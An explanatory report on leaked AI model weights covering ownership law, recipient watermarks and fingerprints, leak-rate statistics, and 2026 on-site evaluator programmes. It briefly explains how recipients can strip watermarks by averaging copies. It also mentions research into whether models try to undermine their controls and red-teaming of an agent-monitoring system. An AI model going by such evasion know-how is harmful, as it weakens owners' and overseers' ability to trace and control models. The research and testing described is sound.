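NovelAI's leaked model probably has descendants too, but their ancestry is much harder to establish. The best-known candidate is Anything V3, an anime image generator that hobbyists began sharing in late 2022.

The evidence in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* is weak. The user who posted Anlatan's notices there cited them as evidence that Anything V3 was infringing, and claimed that its publisher had confessed. But neither notice mentions Anything V3, and both concern notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own checkpoints.

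The accusation is still plausible. Anything V3 appeared within weeks of the leak and took the same sort of prompts as NovelAI's model, and starting from the leaked weights would have saved its makers a lot of expensive training. But NovelAI's training data, tagged anime pictures, was available to anyone, so another group could have trained a similar model without the leak. Hobbyists later used Anything V3 in their own merges, so those models may also derive from the leaked weights.

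The owners' different reactions may help explain why the Miqu family is much better documented. Mensch had joked about the leak, so people who built on Miqu had little reason to hide it. Anlatan was sending legal notices, which gave anyone who had used its weights a reason to keep quiet. If so, Anlatan's attempts to remove the NovelAI model may have made its derivatives harder to find.

### Does anyone own leaked weights?

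wolfram, one of the makers of derivatives, told people that weights produced by a machine have no copyright owner, so nobody can restrict their use once someone has the files. wolfram also argued that models trained on everyone's data should be freely available to everyone.

The legal half of this argument is reasonable, but it isn't settled law. US copyright requires a human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had listed a machine as its only author. A training program calculates a model's weights, and no person chooses any of them. A developer could reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training settings, which makes the result partly theirs. But copyright protects creative expression, and someone who picks a training setting doesn't know what numbers will come out.

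The answer may also depend on the country. When a computer generates a work without a human author, UK law gives the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements. The EU protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble, though it is doubtful that a set of weights would qualify. The Getty case over Stable Diffusion doesn't settle whether a model's owner can stop people copying it, because the copyright dispute was about whether the model infringed other people's works.

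Anlatan's notice to GitHub had a stronger legal basis than its notices to Google because the project included part of NovelAI's own code. People had written that code, so copyright plainly covered it. The notices to Google concerned only checkpoint files and listed the kind of work as "unspecified".

In practice, the uncertainty about whether weights have copyright helps owners. To contest a removal, a user has to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court. If the owner doesn't then sue, the website can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days. Someone sharing stolen files under a pseudonym is unlikely to contest a removal on these terms, so the copyright question rarely comes up.

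The other main option is trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a business has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't require a human author, so it suits model weights well. An owner can use it against the person who took the files and against anyone who knew, or should have known, that they were stolen.

NovelAI would have had a strong claim against its intruders, since it had kept the weights in private storage. Mistral could probably have sued the customer or its employee, at least if their contract required them to keep the model confidential. But Mensch had publicly described the model as "distributed quite openly", and a defence lawyer would have cited that description.

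Trade-secret protection depends on secrecy, so it is much less useful once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model. Trade-secret law also has no equivalent of the DMCA's quick notice procedure, so the owner may have to sue people it can't identify.

### What the licence labels are worth

A licence is valid only if the person granting it has the right to do so. If Mistral had rights in Miqu, none of the hobbyists could grant them to anyone else, whatever licence they posted on their pages. If nobody had rights in it, the restrictions the hobbyists added may not have bound anyone.

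ShinojiResearch placed only its changes to Mistral's weights in the public domain, using a standard dedication called CC0. But Featherless lists the whole Senku model as CC0, without separating those changes from Mistral's weights. A business that read only that label could think it was free to use everything in the file.

Undi and IkariDev chose a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for MiquMaid. 152334H put a "NOMERGE" licence on the 16-bit conversion, but people merged it anyway. One of them was sophosympatheia, whose recipe lists the file.

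sophosympatheia was franker than most, telling users that every model derived from Miqu was suitable only for personal use and that they took on whatever legal risk there was. The warning continued: "Mistral has been cool about it so far". Featherless repeats the substance of this warning and strongly discourages commercial or public use, in a listing on its own hosting platform.

A company that wants to build a product on one of these models would be unwise to rely on any of the labels, because Mistral could still object. Mistral has been patient with hobbyists but might not tolerate a competitor making money from its work, so the leaked models were mainly useful to people who weren't worried about being sued.

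### Switching off hosted access

Owners have far more control when outsiders have only hosted access. In November 2024, for example, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, protested that the company was using them for unpaid work and publicity. They put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos using the testers' access. OpenAI suspended access for all the testers about three hours later.

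Members of the public made some videos in those three hours, and OpenAI lost control of how people first saw its product. The other testers lost their access too. But nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of Sora to convert, merge or upload again, so the protesters' page could no longer produce anything once OpenAI cut the connection.

In April 2026, people without permission used Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a third-party vendor. They got the model's answers but not its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out by cancelling the credentials they used, without having to identify them or persuade another website to cooperate.

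Cutting off access also has limits. The owner has to notice the misuse, which was easy with Sora because the protesters wanted attention. People who quietly use someone else's account may go undetected for much longer. They also keep the answers the model has already given them, and enough of those could help them train an imitation.

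## Can a leaked copy be traced to the person who leaked it?

An owner can trace a leaked model to whoever received that copy if the owner hid a different mark in each copy before sharing it. The mark can't show which person leaked the file, and no owner seems to have announced tracing a weight leak this way.

Mistral may have come closest to tracing a leaked copy, since Arthur Mensch called the one that leaked "watermarked". He didn't say in the statement VentureBeat published that the watermark led the company to the early-access customer, and Mistral doesn't appear to have explained the watermark's role since. The company could have found the source within three days in other ways. It had only a few such customers to ask, it may have sent that version to just one of them, or the employee may have confessed.

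### Ownership marks and recipient watermarks

An ownership mark is identical in every copy of a model, so it can show who made the model but not whose copy leaked. A recipient watermark is different in each copy, so it can show whose copy leaked. Mensch's word "watermarked" could refer to either. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) develop a recipient watermark in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* and cite the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons for doing so. They point out that an owner who proves a leaked model is its own has shown only that somebody broke the terms.

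An ownership mark could still have been useful to Mistral. Before Mensch's statement, outsiders couldn't tell whether Mistral had trained the leaked model or someone else had trained Llama 2 on Mistral's answers. A mark in the weights would have settled this, because training on a model's answers doesn't copy its weights.

Some marks are in the weights, and the owner needs the model file to read them, which is no obstacle when the leaked model is on a public website. Other marks are in the model's answers, so an owner can check for them by sending prompts to a company it suspects of running a stolen model, without seeing that company's files. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond to secret prompts with particular replies, each sensible but unusual. They fitted 24,576 of these prompt-and-reply pairs into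 the model with little loss of performance. An owner may need many pairs, because a prompt can become public the first time the owner uses it as evidence, and a dishonest company could then block it.

### How to hide a code in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published what they believed was the first method for hiding a mark in a neural network. The owner chooses a code, which is a string of 1s and 0s, and a layer of the model to hold it. The owner also generates a secret matrix, a table of random numbers with a row for each bit of the code and a column for each weight. To read one bit, the owner:

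- takes that bit's row and multiplies each number in it by the matching weight;
- adds up the results;
- writes 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

In symbols, where *X* is the secret matrix and *w* the list of weights:

bit *j* = 1 if *X*<sub>*j*1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>*j*2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer has four weights, 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the row for the first bit is 0.5, 1.2, −0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching number in the row and adding the results gives 0.015 − 0.012 − 0.016 + 0.012 = −0.001, so the bit is 0. To make the bit 1, the owner can raise the first weight from 0.03 to 0.034, which changes the total to 0.001.

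A total that close to zero would easily flip back, so the method pushes it further from zero. Uchida and colleagues had the training program reduce a penalty along with the model's errors. The penalty is large when a total has the wrong sign and shrinks as the total moves further onto the correct side of zero. This works because a large network has many sets of weights that perform about equally well, and training can find one that also contains the code.

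The method was tested by hiding 256 bits in one layer of a small network that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. The bits were stored in averages across the layer's filters, 576 numbers in all, because these stay the same if someone reorders the filters, which can be done without changing what the network does. The marked network got 7.97% of test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Writing the code into a finished network without retraining it on the pictures had raised the error rate to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

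The mark was hard to damage by accident. All 256 bits were still correct both after further training and after Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. When they zeroed 80%, only two bits were wrong. Adding a second mark on top of the first made 30.9% of the first mark's bits wrong in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4% in the largest.

They didn't test quantization, since they expected it to matter less than removing weights. That is reasonable because each bit depends on a sum over hundreds of weights, and rounding raises some weights and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel.

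### A different code for each recipient

Uchida and colleagues suggested that owners could identify recipients by marking each copy differently, but their experiments used a single code. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) developed the idea into a system. The owner assigns each recipient a separate code and embeds it by training that recipient's copy a little further, using a secret matrix as before. Five passes through the training data were enough to embed a code in a small network. When a copy leaks, the owner reads its code and looks for the recipient whose code matches.

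Numbering 1,000 recipients takes only 10 bits, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The reason to use a longer code is that the owner can still recognise it when some bits are wrong. Suppose each recipient gets a random 64-bit code, and the owner accepts a match if at least 56 bits agree. An unrelated model should agree with any given bit half the time, like a coin toss. The chance of a false match is then:

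- The number of 64-bit strings that differ from a given code in at most 8 places is about 5.13 billion.
- The number of possible 64-bit strings is 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18.4 billion billion.
- Dividing the two gives about 2.8 in 10 billion.

With 1,000 recipients, the owner makes 1,000 comparisons, so the chance of any false match is at most 1,000 times as high, or about 2.8 in 10 million. The same calculation applies when an innocent recipient's code is compared with a copy issued to someone else, because two random codes agree on only about half their bits.

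A looser rule would allow for more damage to the code but make false accusations much more likely. If the owner accepted 48 matching bits, a code could have 16 errors instead of 8 and still count as a match, but the upper bound on the chance of a false match among 1,000 recipients would rise to about 3.9%.

The owner can do a similar calculation with marks in a model's answers. Nasery and colleagues picked each secret reply at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give it at most a third of the time. If the owner tries 100 prompts and requires more than 60 matches, the chance of a false match is below 7 in 10 million by their formula.

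These figures hold only if the owner chose the secret matrix and codes before the leak. Anyone with a model's file can construct a matrix that reads any code they choose from it, including one that incriminates a particular customer. An owner who wants others to believe an accusation should therefore deposit the matrix and the list of codes with an independent party before sending out any copies.

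### Do marks survive quantization, further training and merging?

People routinely fine-tune, compress and merge models for ordinary reasons, so a mark has to survive all three. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey from 2025, treats them as standard tests, along with pruning, which removes the less important weights. The survey calls further training one of the most common threats in practice. Hobbyists fine-tuned, compressed and merged Mistral's leaked model within weeks.

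Liu and colleagues ran the most directly relevant tests, using a watermark they designed for businesses that receive weights. They tested it on five mixture-of-experts models, the same type as gpt-oss, with about 7 to 30 billion weights. The owner trains 64 small corrections to the model once, then adds a different selection of 16 to each customer's copy. Each of the 16 is chosen from four options, so there are 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. For the smallest model, training the corrections took 1.3 hours on one data-centre chip, and producing each new copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer.

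In tests with up to 10,000 customers, the method identified every unmodified copy correctly. After 300 steps of further training, at least 98% of the code could still be read from the model's choice of experts. Marking the models slightly reduced their accuracy, to 96.9% of the originals' on average, but one model, Moonlight, dropped from 67.4% to 62.7% on school mathematics problems.

Other researchers have tested different kinds of marks:

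- *LineageMark* (2026) describes hiding the marks of four users in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and reading them from the weights. All four survived five light forms of fine-tuning intact.
- *SEAL* (2025) describes a 256-bit ownership mark that its developers could read from either the weights or the answers. Merging damaged it more than any other change they tried.
- *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes recognising models by their answers to specially built prompts. This identifies the original model, not the recipient.
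- *MarkTune* (2025) describes a mark that shows up statistically in the text a model writes. Its developers set the test to give false alarms 1% of the time.

The results below use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Work | Mark read from | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Compression to 4 bits | 100% of the code correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Compression to 3 bits | At least 95.3% of the code correct |
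| *LineageMark* | Weights | Compression to 4 bits | Over 90% of each mark recovered |
| *SEAL* | Weights | Worst of several changes | At most 0.95% of bits wrong |
| *SEAL* | Answers | Merging | At most 4.1% of bits wrong |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Answers | Quantization of Llama 3 8B | 87.5% of copies detected |
| *MarkTune* | Generated text | Compression to 8 bits | Detection down from 96.4% to 75.4% |
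| *MarkTune* | Generated text | Equal merge with another model | Detection down from 96.4% to 58.4% |

Marks in the weights can survive the compression that people usually apply to leaked models. If a tenth of a 64-bit code were wrong, that would be about six bits, and the 56-bit rule allows eight. Marks in the answers are less dependable, and they are less likely to survive merging than compression.

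In two studies, marks usually survived further training, but not always. *EditMark* (2025) reports that its 128-bit mark remained readable more than 90% of the time after three passes of fine-tuning, except in one model, Qwen-7B. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on either of two datasets.

Two papers reached different results for the same older method, Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains a model to give a set reply to an odd prompt. In *DNF* (2026), all the method's marks survived fine-tuning and held up well when the researchers merged a marked Mistral model with another. In *KinGuard* (2026), a version of the method was unreliable after fine-tuning, and its marks quickly disappeared when the researchers merged Llama 2 7B with a mathematics model. *KinGuard*'s new method stayed near 100% in those merges. The папers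 used different models, training data and versions of the older method, so a high survival rate in one paper is weak evidence that a mark would survive in another model.

These figures also call for caution because most come from people testing their own inventions on models much smaller than Mistral's leaked one. However, the changes made to that model would have done fairly little damage to a mark in its weights. The first Midnight Miqu merge, for example, left some layers of the converted leak untouched, so a mark in those layers would have survived.

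### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can remove the marks more easily than one acting alone, because the copies differ only where the marks do. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different mark isn't enough by itself. In its tests, averaging two copies damaged the marks more than any other change, and the averaged model still performed well.

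Owners can choose the codes so that a combined copy still gives its makers away. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with seven recipients and seven-bit codes, two of which are:

- Recipient 6: 1 1 0 0 1 1 0
- Recipient 7: 1 1 1 0 0 0 1

If these two average their copies, the mark stays at full strength wherever their codes agree and cancels out wherever they differ. The owner counts only the full-strength 1s and reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. No other pair of recipients shares 1s in exactly those two positions, so the owner can identify both.

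The length of the code limits this protection. With 13 recipients and 13-bit codes, Chen and colleagues could identify groups of up to three. With 31 recipients and 31-bit codes, they identified every group of up to five in 10,000 random trials, without accusing anyone innocent. As the groups grew larger, the share of culprits they caught fell to about 19%, and they began to accuse innocent recipients. *ZK-Trace* (2026) also criticises the system for assuming that the owner can read every code without errors.

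More recent systems mostly use Tardos codes, which the owner generates partly at random. According to *ZK-Trace*, their length grows in proportion to:

*c*² × log(*N* / *ε*)

Here *c* is the number of recipients working together, *N* is the total number of recipients, and *ε* is how high a chance of a false accusation the owner will accept. Resisting 10 colluders instead of 2 takes a code 25 times as long. Adding recipients has a much smaller effect. If *ε* is one in a million, going from 1,000 recipients to a million makes the code only a third longer.

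Liu and colleagues used codes of this type and show by counting why a short code must fail. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 customers. If each position in the code has four options, the average of two copies can show only 10 combinations at that position. Five positions give 100,000 possible averages, fewer than the number of pairs, so some pairs would look identical, and the owner needs a code with at least six positions.

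In the paper's experiments, eight positions were enough to identify any two colluders among 1,000 customers. Sixteen positions were enough for groups of eight, but only for groups of five if there were 10,000 customers. The paper also reports catching at least one member of groups of up to 100, but only when there were 100 customers in total. A group of 100 then included every customer, so any accusation would have been correct.

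In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave each user a separate key. They also added noise to the unmarked parts of the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that comparing copies wouldn't reveal where the marks were. If several users' keys match a leaked copy, the owner can infer that those users combined their copies.

None of the known leaks shows signs that recipients worked together, and Mistral's customers would have had little reason to. In a gated release, however, one person might get two differently marked copies by applying under two names.

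### What a mark can't show

A recipient watermark identifies which copy leaked, but many people may have had access to that copy. After outsiders got into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies, David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access (Fortune, 2026). Those companies had only hosted access, but a company that receives weights can also let many employees use them. The owner could learn from the watermark which company to ask, and that company would need its own records of who had copied the file.

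The recipient may also be a victim. If a stranger used a researcher's stolen access token to download the weights, the mark in that copy would identify the researcher, and an owner who treated a match as proof of guilt would punish the wrong person.

A mark can also prevent a leak only by deterring people who know about it. Mistral's mark evidently didn't deter the employee, who may not have known it was there. Identifying the customer afterwards could only support a lawsuit or lead Mistral to stop supplying that customer.

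### Which leaks could marks have helped to resolve?

Recipient watermarks would have been most informative in the first Stable Diffusion leak. They could have linked the copy to a single partner organisation or to the account of one of the 1,000 or so approved researchers.

There is no sign that the developers used any marks, and marking each copy would have been a lot of work for a restriction they meant to lift within weeks. Both Uchida's method and DeepMarks already existed, but DeepMarks would have required a separate round of training for each researcher. Hugging Face would also have had to give every applicant a different file instead of the same one, and 1,000 copies of a single 3.9 GB checkpoint take up 3.9 TB. The much faster method of Liu and colleagues came four years later and works only on mixture-of-experts models. The same practical problems applied to SDXL 0.9, where marks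 could also have helped to show whether the leak came from an approved applicant or from Stability AI's own staff or partners.

Recipient watermarks suited Mistral much better, because it supplied only a few customers and could prepare each copy by hand. The leaked files stored between 3.0 and 5.7 bits per weight, and the best recent watermarks survive almost completely in that range. It is unknown whether Mistral's watermark was that durable.

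NovelAI had no outside recipients to tell apart, but it could have marked the copy on each of its servers differently, which might have shown where the intruders got in. An ownership mark would probably have been more useful, because it could have given much better evidence about whether Anything V3 descended from the stolen model.

A mark could have distinguished OpenAI's own upload of gpt-oss from a partner's copy, but only if someone had shared the weights before the launch. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 under its own name, so the source was already known.

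## Which distribution channel produced each leak, and how often do such channels fail?

Mistral is the only owner in the six cases to have publicly confirmed that an outside recipient leaked its weights. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 probably leaked from gated releases. Intruders stole NovelAI's models from its own storage, OpenAI probably exposed gpt-oss by mistake shortly before its launch, and Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 openly, saying it had every right to. Nobody knows how many restricted releases took place without a leak, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such releases leak.

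### The six cases compared

In the last column, a source is "confirmed" if the owner or the publisher has publicly identified it, and "inferred" if only circumstantial evidence points to it.

| Case | Who properly held the weights | Channel that failed | Deliberate? | Time to leak | Did the owner confirm it? | Source of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | About 1,000 researchers, the developers, Stability AI, Hugging Face | Probably the gated release | The 4chan post was; the original loss may not have been | 7 to 9 days after researchers got access | Yes, two months later | Channel inferred, person unknown |
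| NovelAI, October 2022 | NovelAI | The owner's repositories | Yes | 3 days after the image generator went on sale | Yes | Channel confirmed, person unknown |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway, Stability AI, probably LMU Munich | A co-developer | Yes | Does not apply | Called it a leak, then withdrew its takedown request | Confirmed: Runway |
| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Approved researchers, Stability AI, Hugging Face | Probably the gated release | Unknown | 1 to 5 weeks after researchers got access | Indirectly, by asking for a takedown | Channel inferred, person unknown |
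| Mistral, January 2024 | Mistral and a few customers | Customer delivery | Yes, according to Mistral | At most 4 months after delivery | Yes | Channel confirmed, employee unnamed |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI, Hugging Face, probably some launch partners | Probably OpenAI's own storage on Hugging Face | Probably not | Unknown, but about 4 days before launch | Only that "details" had leaked | Channel inferred, person unknown |

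Stability AI, NovelAI and Mistral all acknowledged losing control of a model, but none of them publicly named the leaker. Among leaks by recipients, Mistral's is the best attributed, though the only evidence is the company's own statement.

### Sharing, theft and early uploads

Stable Diffusion, SDXL 0.9 and Mistral's model are the cases relevant to what happens when a developer gives weights to outsiders, because in each one people outside the company were supposed to have the whole file.

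NovelAI's case doesn't belong with these. No outsider had its weights, so refusing to share them couldn't have prevented the theft. The theft is evidence about how one company stored its weights, so it doesn't show whether researchers can be trusted with models.

There is an indirect connection, though, because every recipient has storage of its own. Suppose each organisation that holds a file has a 1% chance per year of a break-in like NovelAI's. If the owner gives copies to ten partners, eleven organisations hold the file, and the chance that at least one of them loses it in a year is:

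1 − 0.99<sup>11</sup> = 10.5%

The 1% figure is invented, and real break-ins may not be independent. But the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders, even when all of them are honest.

The gpt-oss case mostly concerns how companies publish models. Even a developer that gives no outsiders early access has to upload its model before launch, and someone can get a setting wrong. Anthropic made a similar mistake with documents in March 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, which left nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about the unreleased Mythos model, open to anyone. Vetting outsiders more carefully wouldn't have helped in either case.

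Stable Diffusion 1.5 differs from the preceding cases because the partners disagreed about who could publish it. A clear agreement on that point would have helped Stability AI more than better security.

### Did an academic researcher leak any of these models?

Nobody has publicly traced any of these leaks to an academic researcher. The closest thing to a confirmation is Emad Mostaque's remark that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked when Stability AI released them to academics, but it doesn't identify anyone. The AI Incident Database entry states only that the model "reportedly" leaked on 4chan. For SDXL 0.9, the main evidence that researchers leaked the weights is that they had access.

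Owners have confirmed the role of only one recipient, who worked for a business customer. So these cases give little support for refusing academics while sending files to companies. They don't show that academics are safer either, because someone with a research account may well have leaked both Stability AI models.

Suppose one approved researcher did leak Stable Diffusion. Then about 999 others apparently didn't, and the leak rate per person was around 0.1%. If every recipient independently had that chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be:

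- With 1,000 recipients: 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> = 63%.
- With 6 recipients: 1 − 0.999<sup>6</sup> = 0.6%.

A release can therefore be likely to leak even though almost everyone who receives it is trustworthy. The 0.1% figure is only a rough guess. It is probably too high for releases in general because it comes from a release that leaked. But it may also understate how many researchers would eventually have leaked the file, because the others had no reason to once it was on 4chan.

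### Other explanations for the pattern

Giving files to outsiders may not be what made these models leak. They also tended to be small, popular, made by people who favoured open models, and close to a public release. Leaving out the disputed case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compare like this:

| Case | File size | Did the public already want it? | Did its makers usually publish weights? | Was a public release planned? |
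|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.9 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes, "soon" |
| NovelAI | Several GB | Yes | No | None announced |
| SDXL 0.9 | 13.2 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
| Mistral | 25.5 to 48.8 GB | No, few people knew it existed | Yes | None announced |
| gpt-oss | About 65 GB for the larger model | Yes | Not since GPT-2 | Yes, within days |

The five models share only their small size, which may do more to explain why the leaks became famous than why they happened. Few people could run a leaked model that needed many data-centre chips, so there would be fewer posts, test scores and derivative models to draw attention to the leak.

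Public demand is a good explanation for the image generator leaks, since thousands of people had already seen what Stable Diffusion could do in Stability AI's hosted test. Demand can't explain the upload of Mistral's model, because hardly anyone outside the company and its customers knew about the model. It explains only the rush to download the model as its test scores spread.

Some leakers may have thought they were acting in the spirit of the project. Stability AI's announcement of the research release included a comment from an organiser at LAION, a partner whose mission was to make machine learning "100% open. 100% free." A researcher who had read that could easily have seen a leak a week later as harmless impatience. Mistral was also known for open models, which VentureBeat said it often released "without fanfare". An employee at one of its customers may not have realised this model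 was different, which would fit Arthur Mensch's description of the person as over-enthusiastic.

However, companies that favor open models also share weight files more often, which gives them more chances for a leak and could explain the link between openness and leaks.

A planned public release could make a leak seem less serious to the person considering it, but it could also give that person a good reason to wait. Three of the five models were due to come out within days or weeks, so the first effect may be stronger. A planned release doesn't explain the leaks of Mistral's and NovelAI's models, which had no announced release.

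Five cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, particularly since Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 have all four features. A better test would be a large model that a secretive company gave to many outsiders as files, with no plans to publish it. There may be few such cases, because the company would have to be unusually willing to risk its most valuable property.

### Why the cases give no leak rate

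A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of restricted releases. Three of the cases plausibly involve leaks by recipients, which would be a rate of 60% if there were five comparable releases, but 1% if there were 300.

The total number of early-access and restricted research releases is unknown because successful sharing rarely makes the news. A company that sends its model to a hospital or to three university groups has no reason to announce that the weights haven't leaked. Hugging Face alone could host a great many such releases, since gating is a common way to offer early research models.

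The count of leaks is incomplete too. All the known cases became public because somebody posted or left the files where strangers could find them. An employee who quietly gave a copy to a competitor would leave nothing for journalists or hobbyists to discover. Missing releases make the apparent leak rate too high, while missing leaks make it too low, and nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out.

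One remedy is to look for releases that didn't leak. In 2019, OpenAI shared the largest version of its language model GPT-2 with a few research partners before publishing it that November. In 2022, Meta offered OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to researchers who applied for it. Neither release became known for a leak, but that is far from proof that nothing leaked. OpenAI and Meta might not know if one laboratory had given a copy to another.

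At 16 bits per weight, OPT-175B would take up 350 GB, which few people could have run at home. GPT-2's largest version had about 1.5 billion weights, or 6 GB at 32 bits each, so it was not much bigger than Stable Diffusion. If neither model leaked while access was restricted, then a small file doesn't always leak, at least when only a few partners have it for a few months.

A handful of successful releases would still say very little about the rate. Suppose each release has the same chance *p* of leaking. The chance that *n* releases all go without a leak is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

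*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For different numbers of releases without a leak, this gives:

- 2 releases: a true rate of up to 78%.
- 10 releases: up to 26%.
- 100 releases: up to 3%.
- 299 releases: up to 1%.

The 26% for ten releases is an upper limit on the leak rate, not an estimate of it. If more than 26% of all such releases leaked, ten releases would all avoid a leak less than 5% of the time. The same ten releases are also consistent with a true rate of zero. If one of the ten had leaked, the upper limit would be about 39%.

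The calculation also assumes that people would notice every leak. If they noticed only half, ten releases with no known leak would allow a true rate of up to 52%. It further assumes that all releases are equally likely to leak, but a file on a thousand researchers' computers is at greater risk than the same file in one locked room.

### Do files shared with outsiders usually leak?

Leaks from companies in different countries, through different channels, support the expectation that restricted releases will leak. After Stability AI's Stable Diffusion leaked, the company asked applicants for SDXL 0.9 to log in with an academic address, but that model leaked within about five weeks. Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after its announcement. Mistral gave a watermarked model to only a few customers, and it also leaked. Companies may have offered only a small number of much-wanted generative models to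 researchers first and to the public later or never. If so, counting the ones that did not leak would not lower the leak rate very much.

There is also a simple reason to expect such leaks: one careless or determined person among all the recipients is enough.

The opposite view is that these owners didn't try very hard to prevent leaks, because they had little to lose. Stability AI intended to publish both of its models within weeks. Mistral described its model as old and had built it on weights that Meta had already released. As far as anyone knows, the researchers all received identical, unmarked files, and no owner announced any penalty for a leaker. Sharing a file under those conditions carries very little risk. We can't conclude from these leaks that it would be unsafe for a developer to give a dangerous model to a few named people on machines the developer controlled.

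Developers do seem to behave differently when they think a model is dangerous. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaked drafts described Mythos as far ahead of other models at carrying out cyberattacks. The company planned to start with a small group of early-access customers and gradually expand access through its API. Mistral's early-access customers, by contrast, had the model files. If developers routinely keep their most sensitive models on their own servers, the models that recipients can leak will mostly be ones that worried their developers less.

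The pessimists have the stronger argument about large gated releases. When hundreds of people receive the same file after filling in a form, it is reasonable to plan for a leak, and higher stakes might increase the risk by giving someone a stronger motive. There is hardly any evidence about small deliveries under strict control. The nearest case is Mistral's, which doesn't clearly support either side. The model leaked even though the company had few recipients and took at least one precaution, but it no longer considered the model important.

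### What outside evaluators get under the 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The arrangements they have since described provide supervised access and don't appear to involve sending weights to an evaluator's own computers, so they have little in common with a gated release or with Mistral's deliveries.

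Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

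The restriction on architecture strongly suggests that evaluators don't get the weights either, because a weights file reveals much of a model's architecture.

Anthropic has also limited the number of people involved. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the METR group works under enforceable agreements and that its work is kept separate from the rest of METR's staff. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

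OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and included a section on "a secure, on-site environment". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

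The terms for one assessor suggest that it can query checkpoints but does not get the files. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they would get relevant code and datasets, results from training runs, and the ability to send queries to intermediate checkpoints, which is a form of hosted access. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

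Goodfire's work may require more access, since its researchers will analyse models during training and may need to see their internal computations. But they will do this at OpenAI, so they shouldn't need their own copy of the weights. Some other evaluations barely involve the weights. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They needed access to that monitoring system.

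Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly complain that it gives evaluators too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and was glad the programme existed.

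Tight restrictions can make outside scrutiny harder. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about whether companies can keep control of their models. But companies can grant much of what Apollo Research and METR want, such as training records, conversations with staff and freedom to publish, without creating another copy of the weights.

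In these negotiations, the companies also seem to have worried more about information than about files. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later gave up any right to veto METR's reports, but it can still require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

If a company lets its on-site risk evaluators copy the weights, one of them could leak the model, as an employee could. Six evaluators are a much smaller risk than a thousand approved applicants, but they work among colleagues who may far outnumber them. Keeping the weights behind an interface that resists copying would protect the company against leaks by both the evaluators and their colleagues.
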